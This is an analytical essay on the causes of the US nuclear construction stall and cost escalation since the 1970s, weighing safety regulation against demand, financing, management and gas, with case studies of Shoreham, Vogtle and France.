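In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues measured productivity by how much steel and concrete crews installed per hour. Between 1976 and 1987, the rate at nuclear sites fell by 40 percent for steel and 50 percent for concrete, with a steep drop just after the Three Mile Island accident. Productivity fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in American construction generally.

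It is unclear how much of this the regulators caused. In its cost database for 1988, the Department of Energy blamed the spread of safety rules, constant redesign in response to them, and managers who were preoccupied with inspections. Interviews with workers suggested other causes. Manual workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools hadn't arrived, the workspace was overcrowded, or managers had scheduled two trades to work there at once. Missing tools and materials accounted for 27 percent of the unproductive time in a survey at six plants, and Eash-Gates and colleagues consider that problem largely independent of safety requirements.

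According to Department of Energy figures that Cohen used, labour cost about $1,520 per kilowatt in 1987 dollars at the median nuclear plant, $660 at the best ones and $520 at a coal plant. Field supervision alone cost nearly five times as much at the median nuclear plant as at the best. The best plants had to satisfy the NRC too, so strict rules alone don't explain the median plant's labour costs. Cohen blamed changes in the rules during construction, but the figures could also mean that most utilities managed their projects badly. These explanations may both be right, since an unexpected rule change does the most harm to a project that is already badly run.

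### Delay and interest

Nuclear plants with construction permits from 1966 to 1971 took about 60 months to build at the start of that period and about 80 by the end. Those with permits from 1971 to 1974 averaged 120 months. Some utilities delayed construction on purpose because they were short of money or no longer needed the power so soon. But the Office of Technology Assessment reported that plants without long deliberate delays took only about 10 months less than the others. Coal plants took an average of 58 months at the beginning of the decade and about 60 at the end, so the slowdown wasn't common to all power plants.

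Public hearings contributed to the delay. Linda Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and cost. She traced this to the regulators' inability to resolve certain issues.

The cost of a delay depends on the interest rate. Suppose a utility spends an overnight cost *K* evenly over *T* years and pays interest at a rate *r*, compounded continuously. (Continuous compounding gives slightly higher totals than annual compounding.) A dollar spent at time *t* has grown to e^(r(T − t)) dollars by the time the plant opens. Adding up all the dollars gives

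total cost = K × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

For a plant with an overnight cost of $5 billion, the formula gives these totals:

| Interest rate | Built in 6 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 percent | $5.7 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 8 percent | $6.4 billion | $8.4 billion |

Only the product of *r* and *T* matters, so doubling the construction time has the same effect as doubling the interest rate. Starting from the cheapest case, either change alone adds about $0.8 billion. Both together add $2.7 billion, which is $1.2 billion more than the sum of the separate increases.

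For this reason, the percentages of blame that people assign to delay and to high interest rates can't simply be added together. A critic of the NRC can correctly say that building the most expensive plant in the table in half the time would have saved $2 billion, and a defender can correctly say that halving the interest rate would have saved the same amount. Those savings add up to $4 billion, but the difference between the cheapest and most expensive cases is only $2.7 billion.

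Inflation also makes the cost of delay harder to measure, because part of the interest a lender charges only makes up for the falling value of money. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 65 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35 percent a decade earlier. This is compatible with the finding that three quarters of the increase was in overnight cost, because the overnight comparison uses constant dollars. According to the Energy Information Administration, the inflation-adjusted interest rate on reactor loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. In one calculation by the Office of Technology Assessment, with inflation at 7 percent and interest at 12, finishing a plant in 8 years instead of 12 cut its cost by a third in current dollars but by only about 12 percent in constant dollars. The cost overruns that utilities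 announced at the time therefore make delay look more expensive than it was.

Plants that took longer to build also had higher overnight costs, which exclude interest. A 1 percent increase in construction time was associated with a 1.2 percent increase in overnight cost. The Energy Information Administration thought a long schedule was mostly a sign of other problems, such as redesign, backfits and unproductive crews, and warned against treating the time itself as the cause.

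### Shoreham

A utility could also finish a plant and still be unable to use it. In April 1966, the Long Island Lighting Company announced that it would build a reactor at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, for about $65 million, according to News 12's *Power of the People*. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the magazine *Rain* reported that the company was postponing completion and raising its cost estimate almost every year. The next estimate would be nearly $1.2 billion.

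The NRC would not license a plant for full power without an emergency plan, and it expected local officials to help prepare and test one. Suffolk County, and later New York State, refused to do so for Lilco's Shoreham plant. *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant* recounts their argument that Long Island's geography would make any such plan impossible to carry out. By then Lilco had spent nearly $5 billion on the plant. The dispute reached the White House. In a memo titled *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, Roberts (1986), a government lawyer who later became Chief Justice, explained the county's refusal to the president's counsel.

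Shoreham also had technical troubles, including a vibration problem in its backup diesel generators that affected other plants as well, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*. The company eventually ran the reactor at 5 percent power, but never commercially. In 1989 it agreed to give up the plant, which a state agency acquired for one dollar.

Shoreham supports premise 2 in one respect. The county could obstruct the plant because a federal safety rule called for its cooperation. The obstruction was especially expensive because it came when the plant was nearly finished and most of the money had been spent. At 8 percent interest, a four-year delay adds about 38 percent to everything already spent.

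But the NRC did license the plant, six weeks after the company had agreed to hand it over to the state. Richard Kessel, a longtime opponent of Shoreham, told the Long Island Press that it would have operated commercially if the state hadn't made a deal with the company to close it. So the state, not the federal regulator, kept Shoreham shut. The dispute over evacuation explains why Long Island got no power for its $5 billion, but not how a $65 million project had already become a billion-dollar one by the late 1970s.

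Few completed plants met the same fate, but milder opposition may have raised costs elsewhere. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares construction costs across the country and finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more in places with more pro-environmental attitudes and policies. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, partly because it lacked a direct measure of local opposition that could be compared between places.

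### Measuring the effect of regulation

The energy analyst Charles Komanoff made the best-known early attempt to estimate how much safety regulation raised reactor costs, in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). According to the Energy Information Administration, he studied 46 reactors completed between 1972 and 1978, excluding turnkey plants, using regression, a statistical technique for estimating the separate effects of several factors. These included the reactor's size and location, the experience of the firm that designed it, and the country's total nuclear capacity.

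Komanoff used total nuclear capacity as a stand-in for regulation because he thought the industry's growth led to new standards. He found that overnight cost rose in proportion to capacity to the power of 0.577, so each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity raised the cost of a new plant by about 49 percent. When a design firm doubled its own experience, costs fell by only 7 percent. The result was negative learning, meaning that unit costs rose as the industry built more units.

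Komanoff's equation accounted for 92 percent of the variation in cost. But nuclear capacity grew throughout the 1970s, so the regression alone couldn't separate the effect of regulation from that of anything else that steadily got worse in those years. He had other reasons for blaming regulation, since Komanoff (2026) says in *Nuclear Power* that the book also examined the engineering and the underlying causes.

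At about the same time, Soon Paik and William Schriver tried to measure regulation more directly. They studied 65 reactors and scored each year on a "regulation impact index". Costs rose with the index. Experience in designing plants lowered costs, but by less as the index rose. This fits the idea that designers were learning and that new rules kept cancelling out what they had learned. The method's weakness is that every plant in a given year gets the same score, so the index would also reflect any other change that affected the whole industry that year.

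In its study of reactor costs, the Energy Information Administration tried two measures of regulation, a weighted count of the rules and the size of the industry. Neither predicted costs any better than the date when construction began, so the agency used the date instead. Other things being equal, overnight cost rose by about 9 percent for each year that a utility started later. The agency presumed that this was the combined effect of new rules and industry learning. If learning was lowering costs, the rules alone must have added more than 9 percent a year, but if something else was raising costs, they may have added less.

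The agency also couldn't separate the cost of backfits from the cost of bad management, and it considered this one of the most important open questions. Management clearly affected costs. Utilities that ran their own construction built plants for about 35 percent less than utilities that hired an outside manager. Komanoff's 1981 sample had suggested the opposite, but it included only six plants that utilities had designed and built themselves. In a second study, of 34 plants under construction in 1982, Komanoff found that plants engineered by one firm cost 30 percent more than the others. Projects that received stop-work orders cost 15 percent more.

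Costs varied widely among plants under the same federal regulator. In 1982 dollars and excluding interest, Shoreham was on track to cost about $3,500 per kilowatt and Duke Power's McGuire plant $840. Higher wages and shorter building seasons made plants in the Northeast 30 to 40 percent more expensive, which explains some of the gap but far from all of it.

Still, costs also rose for good builders, which may be the best evidence for premise 2. The Office of Technology Assessment compared plants that the same company had meant to be identical, apart from regulatory changes and some management improvements. Florida Power & Light's second St. Lucie reactor, completed in 1983, cost about 50 percent more in constant dollars than the first, completed in 1976. Commonwealth Edison expected its Byron reactors to cost about 90 percent more than its Zion reactors of 1973 and 1974.

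These increases are not far below the industry's average. Construction of the two St. Lucie reactors began in 1970 and 1977, and average overnight cost rose by 52 percent between the reactors of 1970–71 and those of 1976–77. Byron followed Zion by a similar interval, during which the average rose by about 120 percent. So costs rose steeply even when the company and the basic design stayed the same. Incompetence can explain why Shoreham cost four times as much as McGuire, but it doesn't explain well why competent companies paid so much more for their second plant than for their first. Regulation explains this better, though construction workers were also becoming less productive everywhere.

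### What the 2020 study attributes to safety rules

Eash-Gates and colleagues analyzed data on 107 American reactors and found that overnight cost more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that utilities had built in quantity, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. Direct costs are the physical parts of the plant and the labour of installing them. The indirect category covers both regulatory and other work, although some people read "indirect" as "regulatory". For example, it includes the pay of an engineer who documents compliance with a safety rule and that of a supervisor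 who sorts out a muddle over deliveries.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the containment building became more expensive from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety inspectors and quality checks that interfered with work on site, and another 30 percent or so to research and development, such as new designs. They attributed most of the remaining 40 percent or so to crews becoming less effective for reasons, such as low morale, that did not come directly from any rule.

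The first of these figures does not measure regulation's share of the rising cost of nuclear power. The containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. About 80 percent of the increase came after 1987, mainly because Westinghouse adopted a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The company did this partly for safety, but the cost counts as research and development. Low morale may also have been an indirect result of the rules. On the other hand, some quality checks were necessary, and some would have happened without the NRC. The comparison also begins in 1976, after the AEC and NRC had been adding rules quickly for several years.

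So the 30 percent is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the whole plant. It rules out the view that regulation had no significant effect on costs, a view that the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* attributes to some progressive supporters of nuclear power. It also doesn't support blaming the costs entirely on regulation.

Komanoff, who spoke at a huge anti-nuclear rally in 1979, now wants the United States to build more reactors, though not because he thinks the rules have become cheap to follow. In a September 2026 paper with James Boucher, he predicts that new reactors there will have an average overnight cost of $8,200 per kilowatt or less, about half that of Vogtle 3 and 4. He blames Vogtle's cost largely on incompetent management by its main owner, Georgia Power.

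### The backfit rule

In the 1980s the NRC accepted part of the industry's complaint. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC needed to define backfits more clearly and have senior managers review them properly. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule under which a new staff interpretation of an old regulation also counted as a backfit if the NRC imposed it after approving construction. This made it harder for staff to demand changes without calling them new requirements.

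The current version in the eCFR sets two tests for most backfits. The NRC must show in a documented analysis that each change would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at the plant.

The NRC's guidelines don't require a cost justification in two large categories of cases, which are changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements and changes necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The second exception stems from a 1987 ruling by a federal appeals court that the 1985 rule violated the Atomic Energy Act by improperly letting the NRC consider economic costs, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The NRC reissued the rule the next year and kept costs out of decisions about adequate protection. Whether the agency must justify the cost of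 a change therefore depends largely on where it draws the line between adequate protection and anything beyond it.

Nobody can say how much the rule would have saved if the AEC had adopted something like it in 1970. By 1985 utilities had finished or cancelled most of the plants that suffered from changes during construction, and they weren't ordering new ones. The rule also doesn't reduce the cost of requirements already in force when a company applies to build a plant.

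## Causes of the stall other than regulation

By the end of 1978, American utilities had cancelled 52 reactors, all before construction began, so the rule changes that disrupted construction at other plants didn't directly harm these projects. Premise 2 could still be true, because a utility might have seen the trouble at other companies' sites and decided not to build. But utilities had other problems in those years, some of which would have hurt the industry under any safety regulator.

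### Cancellations before Three Mile Island

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) records how far each cancelled project had got.

| Cancelled in | Reactors | Utility had applied for a construction permit | Utility had a permit or limited permission to start work | Construction had begun |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1972–78 | 52 | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| 1979–82 | 48 | 45 | 24 | 18 |

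At least 52 of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, or 42 percent, came before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. (The agency's later count, the source of the 124 total, has 53 by the end of 1978.) *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Nathan Hultman, puts the share at about 40 percent, as does a later article, Hultman and Koomey (2013). They use the figure to argue against the claim that the accident and the rules that followed it ruined the industry. It doesn't rule out regulation in general as a cause, because the AEC had been adding rules since the start of the decade. Federal surveys of delayed nuclear and coal plants, summarised in a document in the NRC's files, found that changes in regulatory requirements had become a more important cause of delay by 1973 and 1974, just before orders collapsed.

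From 1972 to 1982, utilities cancelled 100 reactors but only 39 units that burned coal, oil or gas. Even if all 39 had been coal plants cancelled before the accident, they would be fewer than the 52 reactors cancelled before it. Problems that affected every kind of power plant therefore can't fully explain why utilities cancelled so many reactors.

The agency looked for the reasons in state utility commission rulings or asked the utilities. Lower forecasts of demand were a reason for 52 of the 100 cancellations, trouble raising money for 44, regulatory changes and uncertainty for 38, and the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage for 18. States blocked six reactors by refusing to certify them. Most cancellations had more than one reason. Financing was the only reason for five and cost for another five, but no utility blamed regulation alone.

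These counts don't reliably show how much each reason mattered, as the agency warned. Regulation can contribute to the other reasons without being counted, because a rule that makes a reactor more expensive also makes it harder to finance and makes coal cheaper by comparison. Utilities also had a motive to blame things outside their control, since they often wanted customers to cover their losses, and bad management doesn't appear among the main reasons.

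GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), which covers power plants of all kinds, lists slower growth in demand as the first cause, difficulty with financing as the second and a slow, uncoordinated regulatory system as the third. In another review, GAO found that changing requirements and regulatory delays had made power projects more expensive but had not stopped utilities from supplying enough electricity.

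### Slower growth in demand

A utility that orders a reactor has to predict how much electricity its customers will want a decade later. From 1960 to 1972, American electricity use grew by 7.1 percent a year, fast enough to double in ten years, and most utilities assumed that this growth would continue. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised fuel prices, electricity became more expensive and the economy slowed. From 1973 to 1982, demand grew by only 2.6 percent a year.

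Utilities soon had far more capacity than they needed. They usually aim for a reserve margin of 15 to 20 percent, the amount by which capacity exceeds the highest expected demand. Koomey reports that the national margin jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and stayed at 30 percent or more until at least 1984. By the end of September 1974, utilities had postponed 70 reactors they had already ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Orders collapsed in 1975, and excess capacity explains that timing better than any other cause does.

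The New Jersey utility PSEG was hit especially hard. When the embargo cut crude oil shipments, local refineries slowed down and used less electricity, so demand for PSEG's power fell instead of growing by 7 percent a year. Atomic Insights' *Slowing demand growth gives me a deja vu feeling*, by a supporter of nuclear power, explains that PSEG could drop the reactors it had ordered from a new factory for offshore plants much more cheaply than the one at Hope Creek, where construction was further along. PSEG cancelled four offshore units in 1978, citing lower forecasts.

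The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, had no trouble raising capital, but it still cancelled four reactors in 1982, citing lower demand. The Energy Information Administration judged that TVA couldn't justify finishing at least four more, because the need for them was so far off that even mothballing them until then would cost too much.

People who blame regulation can fairly reply that slow construction made the forecasting errors worse. Suppose a utility expects demand to grow by 7.1 percent a year, but demand grows by only 2.6 percent. The utility's forecast will be 29 percent too high after six years and 67 percent too high after twelve. If reactors had still taken five or six years to build, utilities could have waited for better information before ordering.

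Low growth also wasn't always a good reason to cancel. A new reactor could replace electricity from old plants that burned expensive oil or gas, and the agency thought many of the cancelled reactors would have saved the country money this way. And low growth doesn't explain why utilities preferred coal when they did build. In the early 1980s they planned to complete about 43 gigawatts of coal capacity from 1988 to 1991, but only 11 gigawatts of nuclear.

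### Interest rates and weak finances

High interest rates are especially hard on reactors, and utilities' borrowing costs almost tripled. New bonds from A-rated utilities paid 4.7 percent in 1965 and 13.4 percent in 1980. Over the same period, the share of utilities with bonds rated above Baa, near the bottom of investment grade, fell from 89 percent to 37 percent.

Selling shares was no easier. In 1965 the average utility's shares sold for 2.3 times the value of the assets behind them, but by 1980 for only 0.7 times. Issuing new shares at that price diluted existing shareholders' holdings, so managers had a strong incentive to build as little as possible.

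State commissions set electricity prices, and their methods made reactors look worse than they were. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* gives the example of a $2 billion reactor that replaces an old oil plant. In its first year the reactor saves $263 million in fuel, but customers must pay $471 million towards its capital cost, so their bills rise by $208 million. If fuel prices rise by 9 percent a year, the reactor makes up the difference by the eighth year and saves customers a great deal over its lifetime. A commissioner who had to approve the first bill might leave office before customers came out ahead. Setting prices is also a form of regulation, but relaxing the NRC's safety rules wouldn't have changed it.

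High interest rates fit the timing of the stall less well than weak demand does. Rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, after utilities had stopped ordering reactors. New A-rated bonds already paid 9.2 percent in 1970, during the boom, and only slightly more, 10.3 percent, in 1975, after the collapse. High rates better explain the cancellations of the early 1980s, when utilities gave up plants on which they had already spent heavily. A critic of the NRC can also point out that safety rules increased the amount utilities had to borrow. Regulation may therefore have contributed to some of the 44 cancellations that utilities attributed to financing.

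### Oversized reactors and inexperienced builders

Many utilities ordered reactors far larger than any that had run for long and started building with as little as 10 percent of the design finished, according to Koomey. Any problem engineers found in the first large reactors would then affect dozens of others already on order or under construction.

The Energy Information Administration traced many new safety requirements to unforeseen problems that emerged as larger reactors entered service. If utilities had run a few large reactors for several years before ordering more, engineers could have fixed those problems in the later designs before construction began. Part of the cost that critics attribute to regulation therefore came from the industry's haste. Critics can reply that the agencies handled the problems badly, and in the same study the Energy Information Administration called the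 resulting process "inefficient and cumbersome". But a better regulator would still have had to deal with the problems.

A utility's experience also had a large effect on costs. Among plants under construction in the early 1980s, costs were 8 to 10 percent lower for each site where the utility had built before. A utility with five earlier sites could therefore expect to pay 30 to 40 percent less than a first-time builder. Few utilities had built at that many sites, and more than 40 companies and public bodies were in charge of the 100 cancelled reactors.

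One of them, the Washington Public Power Supply System, lost about $2.2 billion on two reactors it abandoned in January 1982, when they were 25 and 17 percent complete. It also stopped work on another reactor, which was 60 percent complete, after spending $2.1 billion on it. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) put that plant on the cover of its report, but noted that other nuclear plants were very successful and produced cheap, reliable electricity.

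The industry might have learned faster with fewer builders and a few standard designs. Defenders of premise 2 would answer that nobody can repeat a design when the rules keep changing, and that costs rose even for experienced companies building nearly identical plants. They are right that poor management explains the differences between plants better than it explains the overall rise in costs. Still, the industry's structure made rising costs harder to survive, because first-time builders had to cope with new rules while learning to build a reactor.

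### Gas and competitive markets

Natural gas plants are cheap to build but can be expensive to fuel, the opposite of reactors. Gas played little part in the original collapse. transhumanist_atom_understander points out that in 1970 a nuclear executive expected gas to become "absolutely unavailable in the long term". In 1983 the government still regarded reactors as a way to save on gas.

Gas mattered more to the industry's failure to recover. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* says that no construction started between 1977 and 2013 largely because gas seemed more economical and earlier projects had so often run late. The Association doesn't put all the blame on safety rules, even though it is the industry's own trade body. But gas was competing with the actual cost of a reactor, which included the cost of regulation. If reactors had stayed as cheap as they were in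 the late 1960s, it would have been much harder for gas to undercut them.

Competition among electricity producers also changed who would pay for a failed reactor. Previously, each utility had a monopoly in its area and could usually recover most of its losses. For a typical reactor cancelled in 1983, with the cost spread over ten years, investors would have borne about a quarter to a third of the loss, and customers and taxpayers the rest.

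A 1978 federal law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, opened the electricity market to independent producers. Output from non-utility generators, including these producers, rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner whom Koomey quotes, argues that the law halted nuclear construction by shifting the risk of cost overruns and cancelled plants from customers to investors.

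Bradford's explanation can't account for the collapse in orders, which came three years before the law. It is more plausible for the following decades, although GAO's *Reviving the Nuclear Option* found in 1989 that utilities generally weren't planning large plants of any kind, because coal also carried financial and environmental risks. Someone who blames regulation could argue that investors feared nuclear projects partly because regulators had made them unpredictable.

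### What happened to the revival of the 2000s

The combined licence gave the United States a chance to find out what would happen if companies no longer had to worry about getting permission to operate a finished plant. In an earlier debate about reform, some people proposed a single hearing, but its timing mattered a great deal. Resources' *High Costs, Lower Demand Plague US Nuclear Industry* explains that nobody would invest in a plant if the government reviewed it only after it was built.

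The combined licence puts the main review before construction, when the company, the NRC and the public argue over the design, the site and the emergency plan. Afterwards, opponents can get another hearing only if they have evidence that the finished plant has failed or will fail the tests that the licence requires. A county that disliked the emergency plan, as Suffolk County did at Shoreham, would have to object before the company had spent most of the money. The disadvantage is that a builder that wants to depart from an important part of the licensed design may need the NRC's approval while crews wait.

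In the early 2000s the nuclear industry called for about fifty new plants, according to The Nation's *Three Mile Island*, and hoped to make them affordable by building them much faster. Of the 14 reactors that the NRC licensed, companies never started building ten, abandoned two in South Carolina, and finished only the two at Vogtle.

Old-fashioned licensing risk can't explain why companies didn't build the ten reactors, because they already had licences. The usual explanation is cheap gas from fracking. A reader of transhumanist_atom_understander's essay cited a 2015 paper which found that the fracking boom had cut gas prices by more than 45 percent. The essayist suspects that the 2008 financial crisis did more damage by ending growth in electricity demand, since a company can't make a business case for a reactor unless it expects to sell more power. Demand growth had already slowed to about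 1 percent a year. The cost of meeting safety rules may also have contributed.

Georgia Power cancelled an earlier Vogtle 3 and 4 in 1974. The new reactors with those names received their licences in early 2012, and two at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina received theirs weeks later. All four used the AP1000, a Westinghouse design that relies on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling. In both states, the utilities could charge customers for financing costs during construction, so these projects faced less market risk than most.

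Both projects went badly wrong. In 2016 the engineering firm Bechtel reviewed V.C. Summer for its owners and found that the detailed design was unfinished, that the drawings often showed things crews couldn't build, and that the schedule had no firm basis. Westinghouse had taken on much of the risk of cost overruns, as it had with the turnkey plants of the 1960s, and filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. DNA India reported at the time that the owners of all four reactors were reconsidering whether to finish them. V.C. Summer's owners abandoned it that July, after spending about $9 billion. The former chief executive of the main owner later pleaded guilty to fraud over the company's statements about the project's progress.

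Georgia Power and its partners continued the project with about $12 billion in federal loan guarantees. They had expected to pay about $14 billion and to open the reactors in 2016 and 2017, but the project cost more than $30 billion and finished about seven years late. In its review of Vogtle, the Department of Energy blamed an incomplete design, an immature supply chain and an untrained workforce. Covid made things worse, with 800 cases among the workers by the time Origins published *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

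Regulation had some part in this too. The NRC certified the AP1000 in 2006, but in 2009 it adopted a rule that new designs must withstand the impact of a large aircraft, and Westinghouse had to revise the building around the reactor. The NRC approved the revised design only in late 2011. This delay looks like the regulatory turbulence of the 1970s, except that it came before most of the construction. The rule change doesn't explain why suppliers delivered faulty or late components, or why managers kept producing schedules that nobody could meet. The industry hadn't started a new reactor for more than thirty years and had lost much of its expertise. To the extent that regulation caused the first stall, it was indirectly responsible for some of that loss, as were the stall's other causes.

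In a 2023 reply to Andreessen's manifesto, the economist John Quiggin called nuclear power a "dead duck", a technology of the last century with a string of failed revivals in this one. He thought solar power was a much better example for a techno-optimist, since the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of it a year, almost as much as the total capacity of all nuclear plants. That comparison overstates solar's output, because a gigawatt of panels produces much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of reactors. Quiggin's argument is also weaker for the past, because solar can't have caused a stall that began in 1975. He accepts that nuclear power still made sense in the late 1990s, when wind and solar were far too expensive.

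### How much of the stall regulation explains

The causes are easy to list but hard to rank, as transhumanist_atom_understander says, partly because they made each other worse, just as delay and interest did. Many cancelled reactors might have survived if either construction had been faster or demand had kept growing.

The evidence is enough to show that safety regulation was a cause of the stall. It made reactors more expensive and slower to build, and these were the main reasons utilities cancelled more reactors than coal plants.

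Nobody has shown that regulation was the largest cause of the stall. Slower growth in electricity demand is a more likely cause of the sudden drop in reactor orders in 1975. High costs are a more likely reason that orders didn't recover, and regulation caused a substantial but unknown part of those costs.

It is much less likely that the industry would have thrived under lighter rules. In the summer of 1982, utilities had about 580 gigawatts of capacity and an average reserve margin of 33 percent. A 20 percent margin would have required only about 520 gigawatts, so they had nearly 60 gigawatts to spare, the equivalent of more than fifty large reactors. They had this surplus even though they had cancelled about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. Many of the cancelled reactors would have opened later, but utilities no longer expected demand to grow fast enough to need them all.

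Cheaper reactors could still have replaced oil and gas plants, and could have competed with coal in more of the country. In 1982 the government expected new reactors to have a significant cost advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states. With lighter rules, utilities would probably have finished more of the reactors they had ordered and perhaps ordered some others. But they had no use for another 24 a year, the average number ordered from 1966 to 1974. Premise 2 is therefore probably false if it means that orders would have continued at near the old rate. The share of the stall that regulation caused, *s* in the inequality for premise 3, is well above zero but well below 1.

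## What other countries and recent reforms show

American data alone can't show how much of the stall was due to regulation, because so many of the other causes got worse in the same decade. Other countries built similar reactors under different regulators, which allows a rough test of premise 2. If American safety rules were the main problem, reactors should have stayed much cheaper in countries with more accommodating regulators, and those countries should have kept building them. But the countries also differed in who built the reactors, who paid for them and how many they ordered at a time.

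### Reactor costs in seven countries

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published an unusually broad comparison in 2016. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, they collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. That is 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. Lovering and Nordhaus worked for the institute, which supports nuclear power. In a conference abstract titled *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power*, the three point out that two leading earlier studies covered only 157 reactors, all of them American or French.

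Costs followed a similar path in several Western countries. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the findings, early reactors in France, Canada and West Germany became cheaper over time, but costs rose in the 1970s and 1980s, when these countries built most of their fleets. The rise was steepest in the United States, where overnight costs climbed by 50 to 200 percent among the 51 reactors that utilities finished after the Three Mile Island accident. In South Korea, costs fell continuously. Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

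Premise 2 depends on something like this conclusion, because if reactors become more expensive under any regulator, American regulators deserve less of the blame. But the conclusion doesn't establish the premise, because the study listed regulation as one possible influence on costs, along with utility structure, reactor size and international collaboration, and didn't measure how much each contributed.

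Nordhaus wrote in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that only the United States had dramatic cost escalation, that it followed Three Mile Island, and that the country stopped building nuclear plants as a result. The timing is wrong, because American utilities placed their last reactor order the year before the accident.

Two groups of researchers criticised the study in the journal that published it. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that overnight cost leaves out interest. They also argued that the results didn't support the conclusion. After the early years, South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to fall, and its figures came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit. The early American declines came from small demonstration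 plants and the turnkey plants of the 1960s, which are a poor guide to the cost of a 1,000-megawatt reactor begun after 1970.

In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues added that the study gave inconsistent counts of South Korean reactors, ranging from 24 to 28. They suspected that the utility had supplied estimates for some unfinished plants. They preferred their own data on 180 reactors, more than 97 percent of which had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 117 percent for reactors, against 71 percent for hydroelectric dams, 13 percent for coal, gas and similar plants, 8 percent for wind farms and 1 percent for solar plants.

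Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs. They also argued that financing differs so much between countries and periods that including it would hide any trend in construction costs. When asked in *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (Reimers, 2016) about the charge that she had picked convenient data, Lovering said that her critics' own data set had only one British plant, by far the most expensive in the country.

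Lovering is right about overruns, because a reactor that costs twice an unrealistic estimate may still be cheaper than one that meets a cautious estimate. Overnight cost, which excludes interest, is more useful for judging whether new rules made reactors harder to build, while total cost is more useful for judging whether utilities could afford them. A regulator who delays a plant without changing its design adds mainly interest, so a study of overnight costs may understate the effect of regulation.

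The doubts about the South Korean figures are more serious, because South Korea is the study's only clear case of falling costs in the modern period. Koomey and his co-authors also complained that outsiders couldn't check the data. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, but the figures still come from the utility, not an independent source. Still, both sides accept that costs rose at very different rates in different countries, so national policy could have had a large effect.

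### France built quickly, but costs still rose

France is the most useful comparison because it built American-designed reactors under regulators who rarely obstructed them. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which French regulators acted against the government or the state's nuclear research agency. Public opposition also had little effect. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government announced it would order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years.

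France's national utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches and managed construction with its own engineers. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF, recalled that when an engineer had a brilliant idea for an improvement, the company saved it for the next series and left the current one unchanged. In the United States, by contrast, rules changed while plants were being built. French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months for a large sample of American ones.

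French costs rose anyway. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, called the programme a case of negative learning. These are his best estimates for each series, from a later summary, Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*:

| Series | Reactors | Size (MW) | Construction period | Average months to build | Cost per kW (1998 francs) |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
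| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–79 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–85 | 65 | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–87 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–86 | 78 | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–93 | 90 | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–99 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 |

Grubler blames the rise in costs mainly on the industry's own choices. EDF wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted to supply more of the parts, and the research agency wanted a French design to replace the one licensed from Westinghouse. The resulting N4 was larger and more complex, and it had many technical problems. After 1981, EDF needed fewer new plants, so it also stretched out construction to keep its skilled workers employed. The later designs were safer in some ways, but Grubler thinks safety improvements had little to do with the rise in costs.

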